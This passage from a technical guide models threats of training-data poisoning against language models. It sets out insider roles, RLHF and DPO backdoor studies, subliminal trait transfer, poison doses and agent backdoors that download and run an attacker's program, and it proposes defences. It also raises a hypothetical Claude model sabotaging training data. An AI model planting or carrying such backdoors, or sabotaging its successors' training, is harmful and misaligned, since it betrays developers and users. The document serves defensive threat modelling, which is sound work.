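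Even then, the comparison can only find changes on inputs that the developer tests. The attack on insecure code left the model's general-knowledge score almost unchanged, but a test that counted missing security checks would have detected it. A developer could also discard ratings of answers that mostly copy text from the user's prompt, since the attack by Hillel and colleagues relies on the user supplying the false statement. This would also exclude honest feedback on editing and translation, where a good answer often repeats part of the prompt, so the developer might send such ratings to a reviewer instead.

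## Employees, contractors and AI agents inside the pipeline

Limits on each account's feedback do not stop an engineer who can edit the stored feedback directly. Such an engineer is an insider, as are outside contractors who label training data and AI agents that write it.

Insiders often control labels, and some can choose to poison a late stage of training, after which there is little clean training. They may know the filters because they use them or wrote them. Some can also change the data after the last check. If the filters run on Monday and training starts on Wednesday, no filter checks an edit made on Tuesday.

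### What each role can change

The table shows typical arrangements. A threat model should record the actual permissions, which are often wider than a job title suggests.

| Role | What they can change | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels in their own queue, sometimes prompts and answers too | Account, time of each label, sometimes screenshots |
| Data vendor | Anything in a delivery, including items its own reviewers have approved | The delivered files; the names of individual workers may stay with the vendor |
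| Data engineer | Stored data, labels, filters and the order of items | Login, storage and code-change logs, which the engineer may also administer |
| Researcher | Data, code and settings for their own experiments, sometimes shared files | Code changes and the settings of each run |
| AI agent | Whatever its account permits | Its instructions, output and commands, if the developer keeps them |

Annotators have the narrowest access, but changing labels is their job, so a wrong label doesn't look like an intrusion. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend's work for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The friend wrote mathematics questions, marked the first wrong step in a model's reasoning and wrote the correct step. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and its answer, and these reviews made up half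 of the tasks.

The friend knew the projects only by code names such as Cabbage Patch. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that job advertisements for data work very often don't name the final client. This secrecy makes a targeted attack harder, because an annotator who plants a backdoor may not know which company's model will contain it and would then have to try the trigger on several products.

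Vendors bring people into the pipeline whom the developer never meets. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a report by the Dutch research centre SOMO, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries, and some contracts pass through further subsidiaries. Anyone who handles the data along the way could change it after the last reviewer has approved it.

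Companies keep detailed records of many of these workers. A Kenyan worker told Arends that her employer, Sama, used a biometric check-in and logged her attendance, while Meta's system tracked her breaks and productivity. Outlier workers described software that captured screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source told the outlet that the software was meant to ensure accurate payment. Such records can help an investigator find out who entered a suspicious label, but they measure time and speed, so they may miss a malicious annotator who works at a normal pace.

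Engineers and researchers can do more damage and leave fewer traces in the data. An engineer who loosens a filter, or deletes the honest examples on some subject, leaves no poisoned item to find. Researchers routinely run unusual code that fails, so a colleague may not notice a deliberate failure. An AI agent often works through an employee's account, and the logs will show its actions as the employee's unless the developer gives it a separate account.

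### An annotator who rewards harmful answers

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies what a malicious annotator could do to a chatbot's safety training when it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers and trains on the reward model's scores.

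The attacker in this study writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret trigger to them, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests as usual but answers any harmful request that contains the trigger. The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping their labels in a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 conversations, where the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers.

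The table gives results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poisoned share | Conversations | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

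Only 212 poisoned conversations made the reward model score the harmful answer higher in most cases where the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

The final chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters both needed about 5% poison. One reason is that the annotator has no direct control over the second stage, in which the chatbot writes the answers and the reward model scores them. Accuracy also records only which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning responds to the size of the difference. RLHF normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. If training fully optimised the score minus this penalty, the new model π would satisfy:

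$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{safe})} \; e^{(r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{safe}})/\beta}$$

Here r is the reward model's score. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. If the harmful answer scores β higher, the rate rises only to 2.7%. If it scores 5β higher, the rate rises to 60%. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's preference for harmful answers grew stronger with more poisoned data, which helps explain why an amount of poisoned data that reverses the reward model's ranking may still be too small to change the chatbot. Real training also stops well before this optimum, and a chatbot that never writes a harmful answer during training can't be rewarded for one.

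The 5% figure depends on the training set-up. With 3% poison, the attack worked if the second stage ran for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one subject, such as murder. The researchers also made assumptions that favor the attacker, namely that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the second stage and doesn't check for bad labels. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger might never appear in that stage.

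Rando and Tramèr thought it was probably impractical to poison 5% of the preference data. That is reasonable for one annotator among hundreds, but a vendor that supplies a tenth of the data could reach 5% by altering half of what it delivers.

Later work found effects with less poisoned data. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained with DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data. DPO skips the reward model, so it lacks the two-stage training that made RLHF more resistant. *SAFER* also reports that Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. They chose which labels to flip by ranking the examples, which is easier for an engineer who can see the whole dataset than for an annotator who sees one queue. These studies used different models and had different aims, so the percentages don't show how much less resistant DPO is than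 RLHF.

Some attacks would also be hard for a reviewer to recognise. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, in which an annotator flips labels so that the chatbot gives unusually long answers after a trigger. A preference for the longer of two answers looks like a matter of taste. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a flipped preference affects the finished model less directly and less predictably than a changed numerical reward, which makes the attacker's task harder.

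### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case is that of Tian Keyu, an intern whom ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed in August 2024. That October, social media users claimed that an intern had tampered with thousands of graphics processors and caused more than $10 million in damage. eWeek reports that ByteDance denied damage on this scale. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, the company admitted that the intern had interfered with a research project's training tasks, but said that commercial projects and its large models were not affected.

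ByteDance then sued Tian. TechNode (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It sought RMB 8 million ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as the company's large language model training infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement.

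The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay RMB 500,000 for breach of contract and rejected the RMB 8 million claim and the demand for an apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. Accounts differ on whether the RMB 500,000 includes the wages he lost or is in addition to them.

In a podcast that month, Tian admitted using a program written with GPT to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times over ten days. If that is all he did, he did not poison any data, because stopping a job wastes time and computing power but doesn't change what the finished model learns.

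Former colleagues responded with a document alleging that the interference lasted more than four months and affected two projects. Three gave their names, and ifeng found public profiles that partly supported their identities. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises two allegations that concern data. Tian allegedly altered stored text features, the numbers calculated from captions, that an image generator was training on. He also allegedly changed the code that distributes training items among machines, so that the model saw some items dozens of times and missed many others.

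The first would be untargeted data poisoning. The second would change what the model learned without altering any stored data, so checking the files would not detect it. Both allegations come from one side, and Tian had not publicly responded to them when Huxiu published its article. The reported judgment for breach of contract doesn't establish whether they are true. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a critical website, also makes the unproven claim that Tian modified colleagues' trained weights, which would be model poisoning.

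The colleagues' account is useful even if some of the allegations turn out to be wrong. They describe spending months on unstable training runs, when it was hard to tell a sabotaged machine from faulty hardware or bad settings. They say Tian attended the meetings where the team discussed what to check next. On 30 July 2024, a team member happened to find modified code on one machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owners had used it.

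### Why so few cases are public

Other recent insider cases involve secrets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a US judge sentenced the former Google engineer Linwei Ding to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, cover an alleged attempt to record people at OpenAI. Sama workers told Arends that managers had searched for whoever leaked information to journalists about recordings from Meta's smart glasses. These cases show that insiders can misuse their access to read or leak data, but not that they can change it.

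Unauthorised changes to a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions it is given before each conversation, also don't count as poisoning, because they leave the training data and weights unchanged. An employee who edits the prompt can change the chatbot's answers to every user at once, but restoring the old prompt ends the effect, and the altered text shows what the employee did.

Tampering with training data is harder to recognise than theft. A stolen file leaves a copy in the wrong place, but a wrong label looks like any other mistake and a sabotaged run looks like a technical fault. Companies that discover tampering have little reason to publicise it, and ByteDance commented on its case only after rumours had spread. According to Dias, large technology companies usually don't disclose their data suppliers, and workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Insiders' own claims can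 also be hard to check, as with the report that Poison Fountain's members work for major AI companies. The small number of public cases is therefore poor evidence that insider poisoning is rare.

### Models that write and grade training data

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. A model can therefore do the work of a vendor, an engineer and a reviewer on the same project. In the worst case Anthropic describes, Claude deliberately inserts bugs or designs flawed experiments, which could make the next generation of models less safe. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not as something that has happened.

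A model can also pass on a trait without anyone intending it and without any visible sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any reference to cats from its answers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers. When asked 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, the student may name cats more often, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

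According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Code and written reasoning could carry a trait as well as numbers could. In most of these experiments, the teacher and the student had to start from the same base model.

A simplified version of a proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change in weights, Δ_T. The student starts from the base model and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on some input. If J describes how the base model's output on that input changes with its weights, and η is the step size, the student's change Δ_S is approximately:

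$$\Delta_S \approx \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in other respects too. If the student starts from a different base model, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, and it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, while most experiments give the teacher its trait through a prompt.

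Traits may sometimes pass between models that don't share a base. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Aden-Ali and colleagues transferred a trait between different architectures by using ordinary language instead of numbers. They suggest that Cloud and colleagues' attempts across models mostly failed because number sequences carry traits poorly. A developer who generates data with a different base model probably reduces the risk but can't assume it is gone.

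Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. If this is right, developers who update all the weights face less risk. The claim is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

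The main concern for a threat model is a person who can edit the teacher model's instructions or replace the teacher with an altered copy. This person never has to touch the training data, and neither a human reader nor a content filter would find anything wrong with the data. Testing the student model for the teacher's trait may also miss the attack. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher can appear as a different trait in the student, and measures how strongly each teacher trait affects a range of student answers.

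### Defences against insiders

Separation of duties means that no single person can complete an attack. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write a prompt and another rank the answers. A malicious writer could still add the trigger, but an honest ranker would choose the harmless answer, so the reward model would not learn to reward harm. A malicious ranker could choose harmful answers but couldn't add the trigger. This adds little work, although the ranker has to read someone else's prompt. The defense fails if the two cooperate, so the developer should assign pairs at random.

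An engineer who changes a filter should not be the only person to approve the change, and a model that writes training data should not be the only one to grade it. Two copies of one model are much less independent than two people, because both copies share any fault in their weights.

Overlapping labels, where several annotators label the same item, make it harder for one person to decide the outcome. Suppose 5% of a large pool of annotators are malicious and the developer takes the majority of three randomly chosen labels. The chance of a malicious majority is:

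$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

With a single label, it would be 5%. But one malicious annotator can still decide the result when the two honest ones disagree, as they often do when judging preferences. Three labels also cost three times as much.

A cheaper option is to have trusted reviewers relabel a sample of each annotator's work. If honest annotators disagree with the reviewer on 30 of 100 comparisons, one who reverses every choice would disagree on about 70 and stand out. One who reverses only a tenth of their choices would disagree on about 34, which could easily be chance. Sampling therefore works best against annotators who poison a large share of their labels. When a vendor supplies the annotators, the developer needs a stable identifier for each worker, because a few malicious workers would barely change the vendor's average disagreement rate.

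Engineers can bypass both measures by editing the labels afterwards. Tamper-evident logs make such edits visible. Each entry e_i contains a record of a change, and the system calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the system regularly sends the latest hash to storage that the engineers can't write to, others can detect any rewriting of the earlier history. The log doesn't prevent bad changes, and it misses changes that bypass the logging system, so the developer should also compare the data with the approved hashes when training starts. The ByteDance allegations are a reason to extend this check to the training code and its libraries, and to record which items the model actually receives.

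Generated data needs a provenance record that identifies the model version, its base model, any fine-tuning, the full system prompt, and any models that filtered or graded the output. The model's name alone is not enough, because in the cat experiment the teacher differed from the base model only in its prompt. With a complete record, a developer who suspects a problem can generate the same kind of data without the suspicious prompt, train a second student on it, and compare the two students.

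## Estimating how much access is enough

Overlapping labels, tamper-evident logs and provenance records all cost money, so a developer has to decide which people could do enough damage to justify the expense. The answer depends partly on how much poisoned data an attack requires and how much of its effect survives later training.

### The fixed-share assumption

Older work usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set that share at 0.1%. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and preference data.

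The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger, one to make the model write gibberish, one to make it repeat its confidential instructions and one to make it answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. In that attack, poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models had too little pretraining to learn such a complex pattern.

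The gibberish attack was the strongest, so it was also tested with less poison. It still clearly worked after fine-tuning when poison made up 0.001% of the data, but not at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a model's training data. Carlini's team had estimated that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia, and Zhang's team multiplied this by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo dataset to get about 0.27%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens for Olmo 3, so the same calculation gives 0.0026%. That is nearly forty times less than 0.1%, but still more than the 0.001% that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

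To compare such studies, a developer has to convert shares into counts. If the poison makes up a share r of a dataset of D tokens, and each poisoned document has ℓ tokens, the number of poisoned documents is:

$$n = \frac{rD}{\ell}$$

In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens and 0.0005% is 500,000. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so we can't tell from their results whether an attacker with a larger dataset to poison would need to poison the same share of it or only the same number of tokens.

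### 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the dataset by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

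The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size tested, while 100 were never enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens.

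In tokens, this threshold roughly agrees with the gibberish results of Zhang and colleagues. In the newer experiments, about 168,000 tokens were too few and 420,000 were enough. In the older ones, 100,000 tokens had no clear effect, but 1 million had one. An exact comparison isn't possible because the older study measured the effect after fine-tuning and used much shorter documents.

A second set of experiments used the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison added. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned items the model had seen. Adding the poison a quarter of the way through the original training worked about as well as adding it almost at the end. When they packed many poisoned items into the same training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because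 the model has to learn the behaviour over several steps. An attacker is therefore no worse off if the poisoned documents end up scattered at random.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only after a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An equation they fitted to the results gives the attack success rate (ASR) for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

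$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. Extended to the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in the Olmo recipe, it gives 35, but the researchers warn against relying on it that far outside the tested range because other equations could fit the same results. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, and the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

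The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The poison's position also mattered. Placing it at the end of Llama's fine-tuning worked well when the learning rate stayed constant and there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but not when the rate declined steadily. An insider who can choose the order of the data therefore doesn't always gain by putting the poison last.

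### What later training removes

The figure of 250 documents applies to models straight after pretraining. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, mainly gibberish, so the results don't show how many documents it would take to plant a subtler backdoor, such as one that inserts faults into code.

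They did test how long their other backdoors lasted. Further clean pretraining eroded the German backdoor at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. It also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried such phrases would be less likely to find the backdoor. The harmful-answer backdoor in Llama was less durable. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on up to 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero.

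In another test, the researchers imitated safety training by fine-tuning the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. With 2,000 examples, the backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared, and about 100 were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. This test is optimistic because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't deliberately choose such examples. Ordinary safety training may still teach the opposite by chance, because it trains models to refuse harmful requests. This could be why Zhang and colleagues' attack on such requests failed.

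In their work on "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a lot of malicious data, which requires access that someone who can only publish web pages doesn't have.

### Poisoned pretraining and AI agents

A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent, which can act on a user's computer, than in a chatbot that only writes text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing commands. The later training was all clean and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

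The attacker wanted the agent to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the company's own employees would supply in their normal work. The researchers also compared poison written as example conversations that showed the behaviour with poison written as ordinary prose that described it as a fact.

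At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger when the poison was prose, and for 3.2% when it consisted of conversations. These figures count a request as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The table gives results for the prose poison after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

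| Model size | File-path trigger, any of 32 attempts | File-path trigger, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Later training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, and was 92.7% at the end of training. The base model showed the behaviour less often because it hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore underestimate such a backdoor. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal it.

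Hu and colleagues argue that any-of-32 is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But their test gives the agent the same request 32 times, whereas different users make different requests. If each new request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m requests is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

For the rare string and the largest model, p is 1.8%, so 32 different requests would have about a 44% chance of triggering the command at least once, roughly four times the any-of-32 figure of 10.5% in the table. Repeating a request helps the attacker less because some requests almost never trigger the command. The any-of-32 figure therefore overstates the risk to a person who makes one request and can understate the risk across many users. A threat model should start from the one-attempt rate and adjust it for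 the expected number of requests.

### How far the dose can fall

At 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 short documents, which is a lot for an outsider to place. Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses, but with the weaker trigger (the rare string) and only one training run per dose. In the 4-billion-parameter model, any-of-32 success fell from 20.0% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%.

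The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 requests. In single attempts, the rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 outputs. The same model produced no such commands without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but very small. In the main experiments, a few poisoned models produced the command without the trigger in up to 0.06% of outputs. The higher result at the lower dose also suggests that these single runs are noisy.

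In further runs, the researchers trained each model on a dataset proportional to the model's size. The table combines these runs with the low-dose runs above, and all of them are for the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | Model and dataset | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 0.0001% | 0% |
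| 2,500 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4B, 100 billion tokens | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4B, 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes. These five failures show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model. They are still consistent with the gibberish experiments. The documents here had only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain roughly an eighth as much text, and the behaviour is harder to learn.

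The runs with 50,000 documents are more puzzling, because the attack worked best on the middle-sized of the three models. If only the count mattered, the three results should have been similar, and if larger models were simply more vulnerable, the attack should have worked best on the largest. It also worked better on the middle model than in the three main runs with 1.7-billion-parameter models, which used ten times as much poison and averaged 4.0%. Chance differences between runs could explain much of this, since those three runs ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Until someone repeats these experiments, a developer can't tell whether an agent backdoor depends on the count, the share or both.

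### Medical misinformation

Planted false claims need no trigger, so they can affect any user who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues added medical misinformation to The Pile, an open collection of training text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data and increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks.

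For a product that answers millions of medical questions, even a small rise in the rate of harmful answers would affect many people. Carew, a clinician who summarised the study, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

The overall share may also be the wrong figure for this kind of attack. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The data contains few true claims about a rarely mentioned medicine, so an attacker would plausibly need less poison to teach a model a false one. A developer can at least count how many clean documents mention each subject that matters to its users.

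Another option is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared models' output with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. It doesn't require knowing how a false claim reached the model, but it only works for subjects that the graphs cover.

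### Does the effect grow or shrink with model size?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour after clean training, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with brand preferences. Depending on which result they trust, developers would expect a very large model either to be an easy target or to be protected by fine-tuning.

Differences in what the models had to do may help explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' agent had to write a complete command, which a small model may do badly even if it has learned the association. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, so their smallest model didn't need that skill. Any-of-32 scoring doesn't explain the disagreement, since the one-attempt rate for the file-path trigger also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

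The format of the poison affects how strong its effect is, but probably not whether the effect is stronger or weaker in larger models. The file-path backdoor was strongest in the largest model whether the poison was prose or example conversations, and the brand poison had less effect on larger models in every format.

The type of behaviour is the most promising explanation. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains a secret trigger, so it does little to train away the response, whereas general training in balanced answers might weaken a brand preference. Results on other behaviours partly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat their instructions, a behaviour that also has a trigger and takes some skill. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and neither their experiments nor the 250-document ones showed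 a clear trend with model size for it. However, the false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger and still affected models of up to 7 billion parameters after fine-tuning, so the lack of a trigger alone does not make poison fade.

The amount of training data also differs. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter at every size. Part of the growth with size could therefore come from training the larger models on fewer tokens per parameter. The runs with proportional datasets would have been a good test of this if they had been repeated.

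To settle the question, someone would have to plant both kinds of poison in the same series of models and give them all the same later training. Until then, anyone writing a threat model should not lower their estimate of the risk because a model is large or small.

### A procedure for a defensible range

A developer can use this evidence to estimate a range, but not a single reliable number, and can record the assumption behind each end of the range.

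The developer first names the behaviour and finds the published attack that most resembles it. The developer then records the smallest dose that worked in that attack, in documents and in tokens, and whether the researchers measured it before or after later training. A dose measured before fine-tuning may be too small to affect the finished product. The smallest successful dose is also not a proven minimum, because someone may find a more efficient attack.

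Next, the developer calculates the dose for their own dataset twice, once assuming that the number of poisoned examples matters and once assuming that their share of the data does. There is good evidence that the number is what matters for attacks that make a model produce gibberish. For other behaviours, the estimated range should include both results.

The last step is to divide each dose by the inclusion probability for the route. This probability is close to 1 for an engineer who can edit the final files, but it may be a few per cent or less for a web author. The web author's figure should be estimated from text of the same kind as the poison, since filters treat gibberish and prose differently.

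The table does this for the agent backdoor and a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's. It uses Hu and colleagues' lowest dose for a trace effect and their main dose for a strong effect. For the web author, the calculation assumes that the crawler finds every page and that 4% of pages survive curation, about the share of documents Olmo 3's curation kept.

| Assumption | Documents an engineer must insert | Pages a web author must publish |
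|---|---|---|
| Count matters, trace effect | 2,500 | 62,500 |
| Count matters, strong effect | 500,000 | 12.5 million |
| Share matters, trace effect | 147,500 | 3.7 million |
| Share matters, strong effect | 29.5 million | 740 million |

The developer then compares these figures with what each person could do before the deadline. An engineer could insert 500,000 generated documents with a script, so write access is enough if only the number of documents matters, and might be enough even if their share of the training data matters. A lone web author could perhaps publish 62,500 varied pages, but would gain very little from them. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles in 2024 are in the right range for a trace effect under either assumption, but too few for a strong one under both. The developer can therefore treat write access as sufficient for this attack, and assume that only a large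 organisation could carry it out through the open web.

If a person's capacity falls inside the range, the developer needs to test their own pipeline. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in real training runs at several doses and checking which still work at the end. One such backdoor might make the model add a particular polite phrase after a secret string. This test covers all the developer's later training, including midtraining, whose effect on poison Hu and colleagues list as unknown.

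The developer should test several harmless behaviours of varying difficulty on datasets of different sizes, which would help show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters. A harmless phrase may survive where a harmful answer would not, because safety training does not target it. For harmful behaviours, the result is therefore more useful as a cautious estimate than as a prediction.

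## Choosing controls and working through one pipeline

After estimating how much poisoned data each person could add and how much an attack would need, a developer can decide which routes to protect first.

### The order of work

The first step is to list every source of training data and everyone who can add to it, change it or delete from it. The list should include the examples that train filters and reward models, which are easy to forget. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends keeping external data, data under preparation, training files and data collected from users in separate storage areas with separate access rights. This makes the list easier to compile because only a few people have access to each area.

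The second step is to estimate each route's reach, meaning the number of items one person could get into the final training files before the deadline. Dividing this by the dose from the most similar published attack gives a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{items the person can get into training}}{\text{items the attack needs}}$$

The dose is usually a range, so the ratio is too. The person's access is probably sufficient if the whole range is above 1 and probably insufficient if the whole range is below 1.

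The developer then ranks the routes by the upper end of the ratio, because overlooking a workable attack is usually worse than guarding against one that would have failed. The ranking must also account for the possible damage and for who has access, since two engineers on the payroll pose a different risk from an unknown number of strangers with free accounts.

The developer applies controls to the highest-ranked threats first and tests each control before relying on it. The developer needs to repeat the exercise when the company adds a data source, widens someone's permissions, or changes a filter or training method, and when researchers publish an attack that works with less poisoned data.

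### Controls that serve every route

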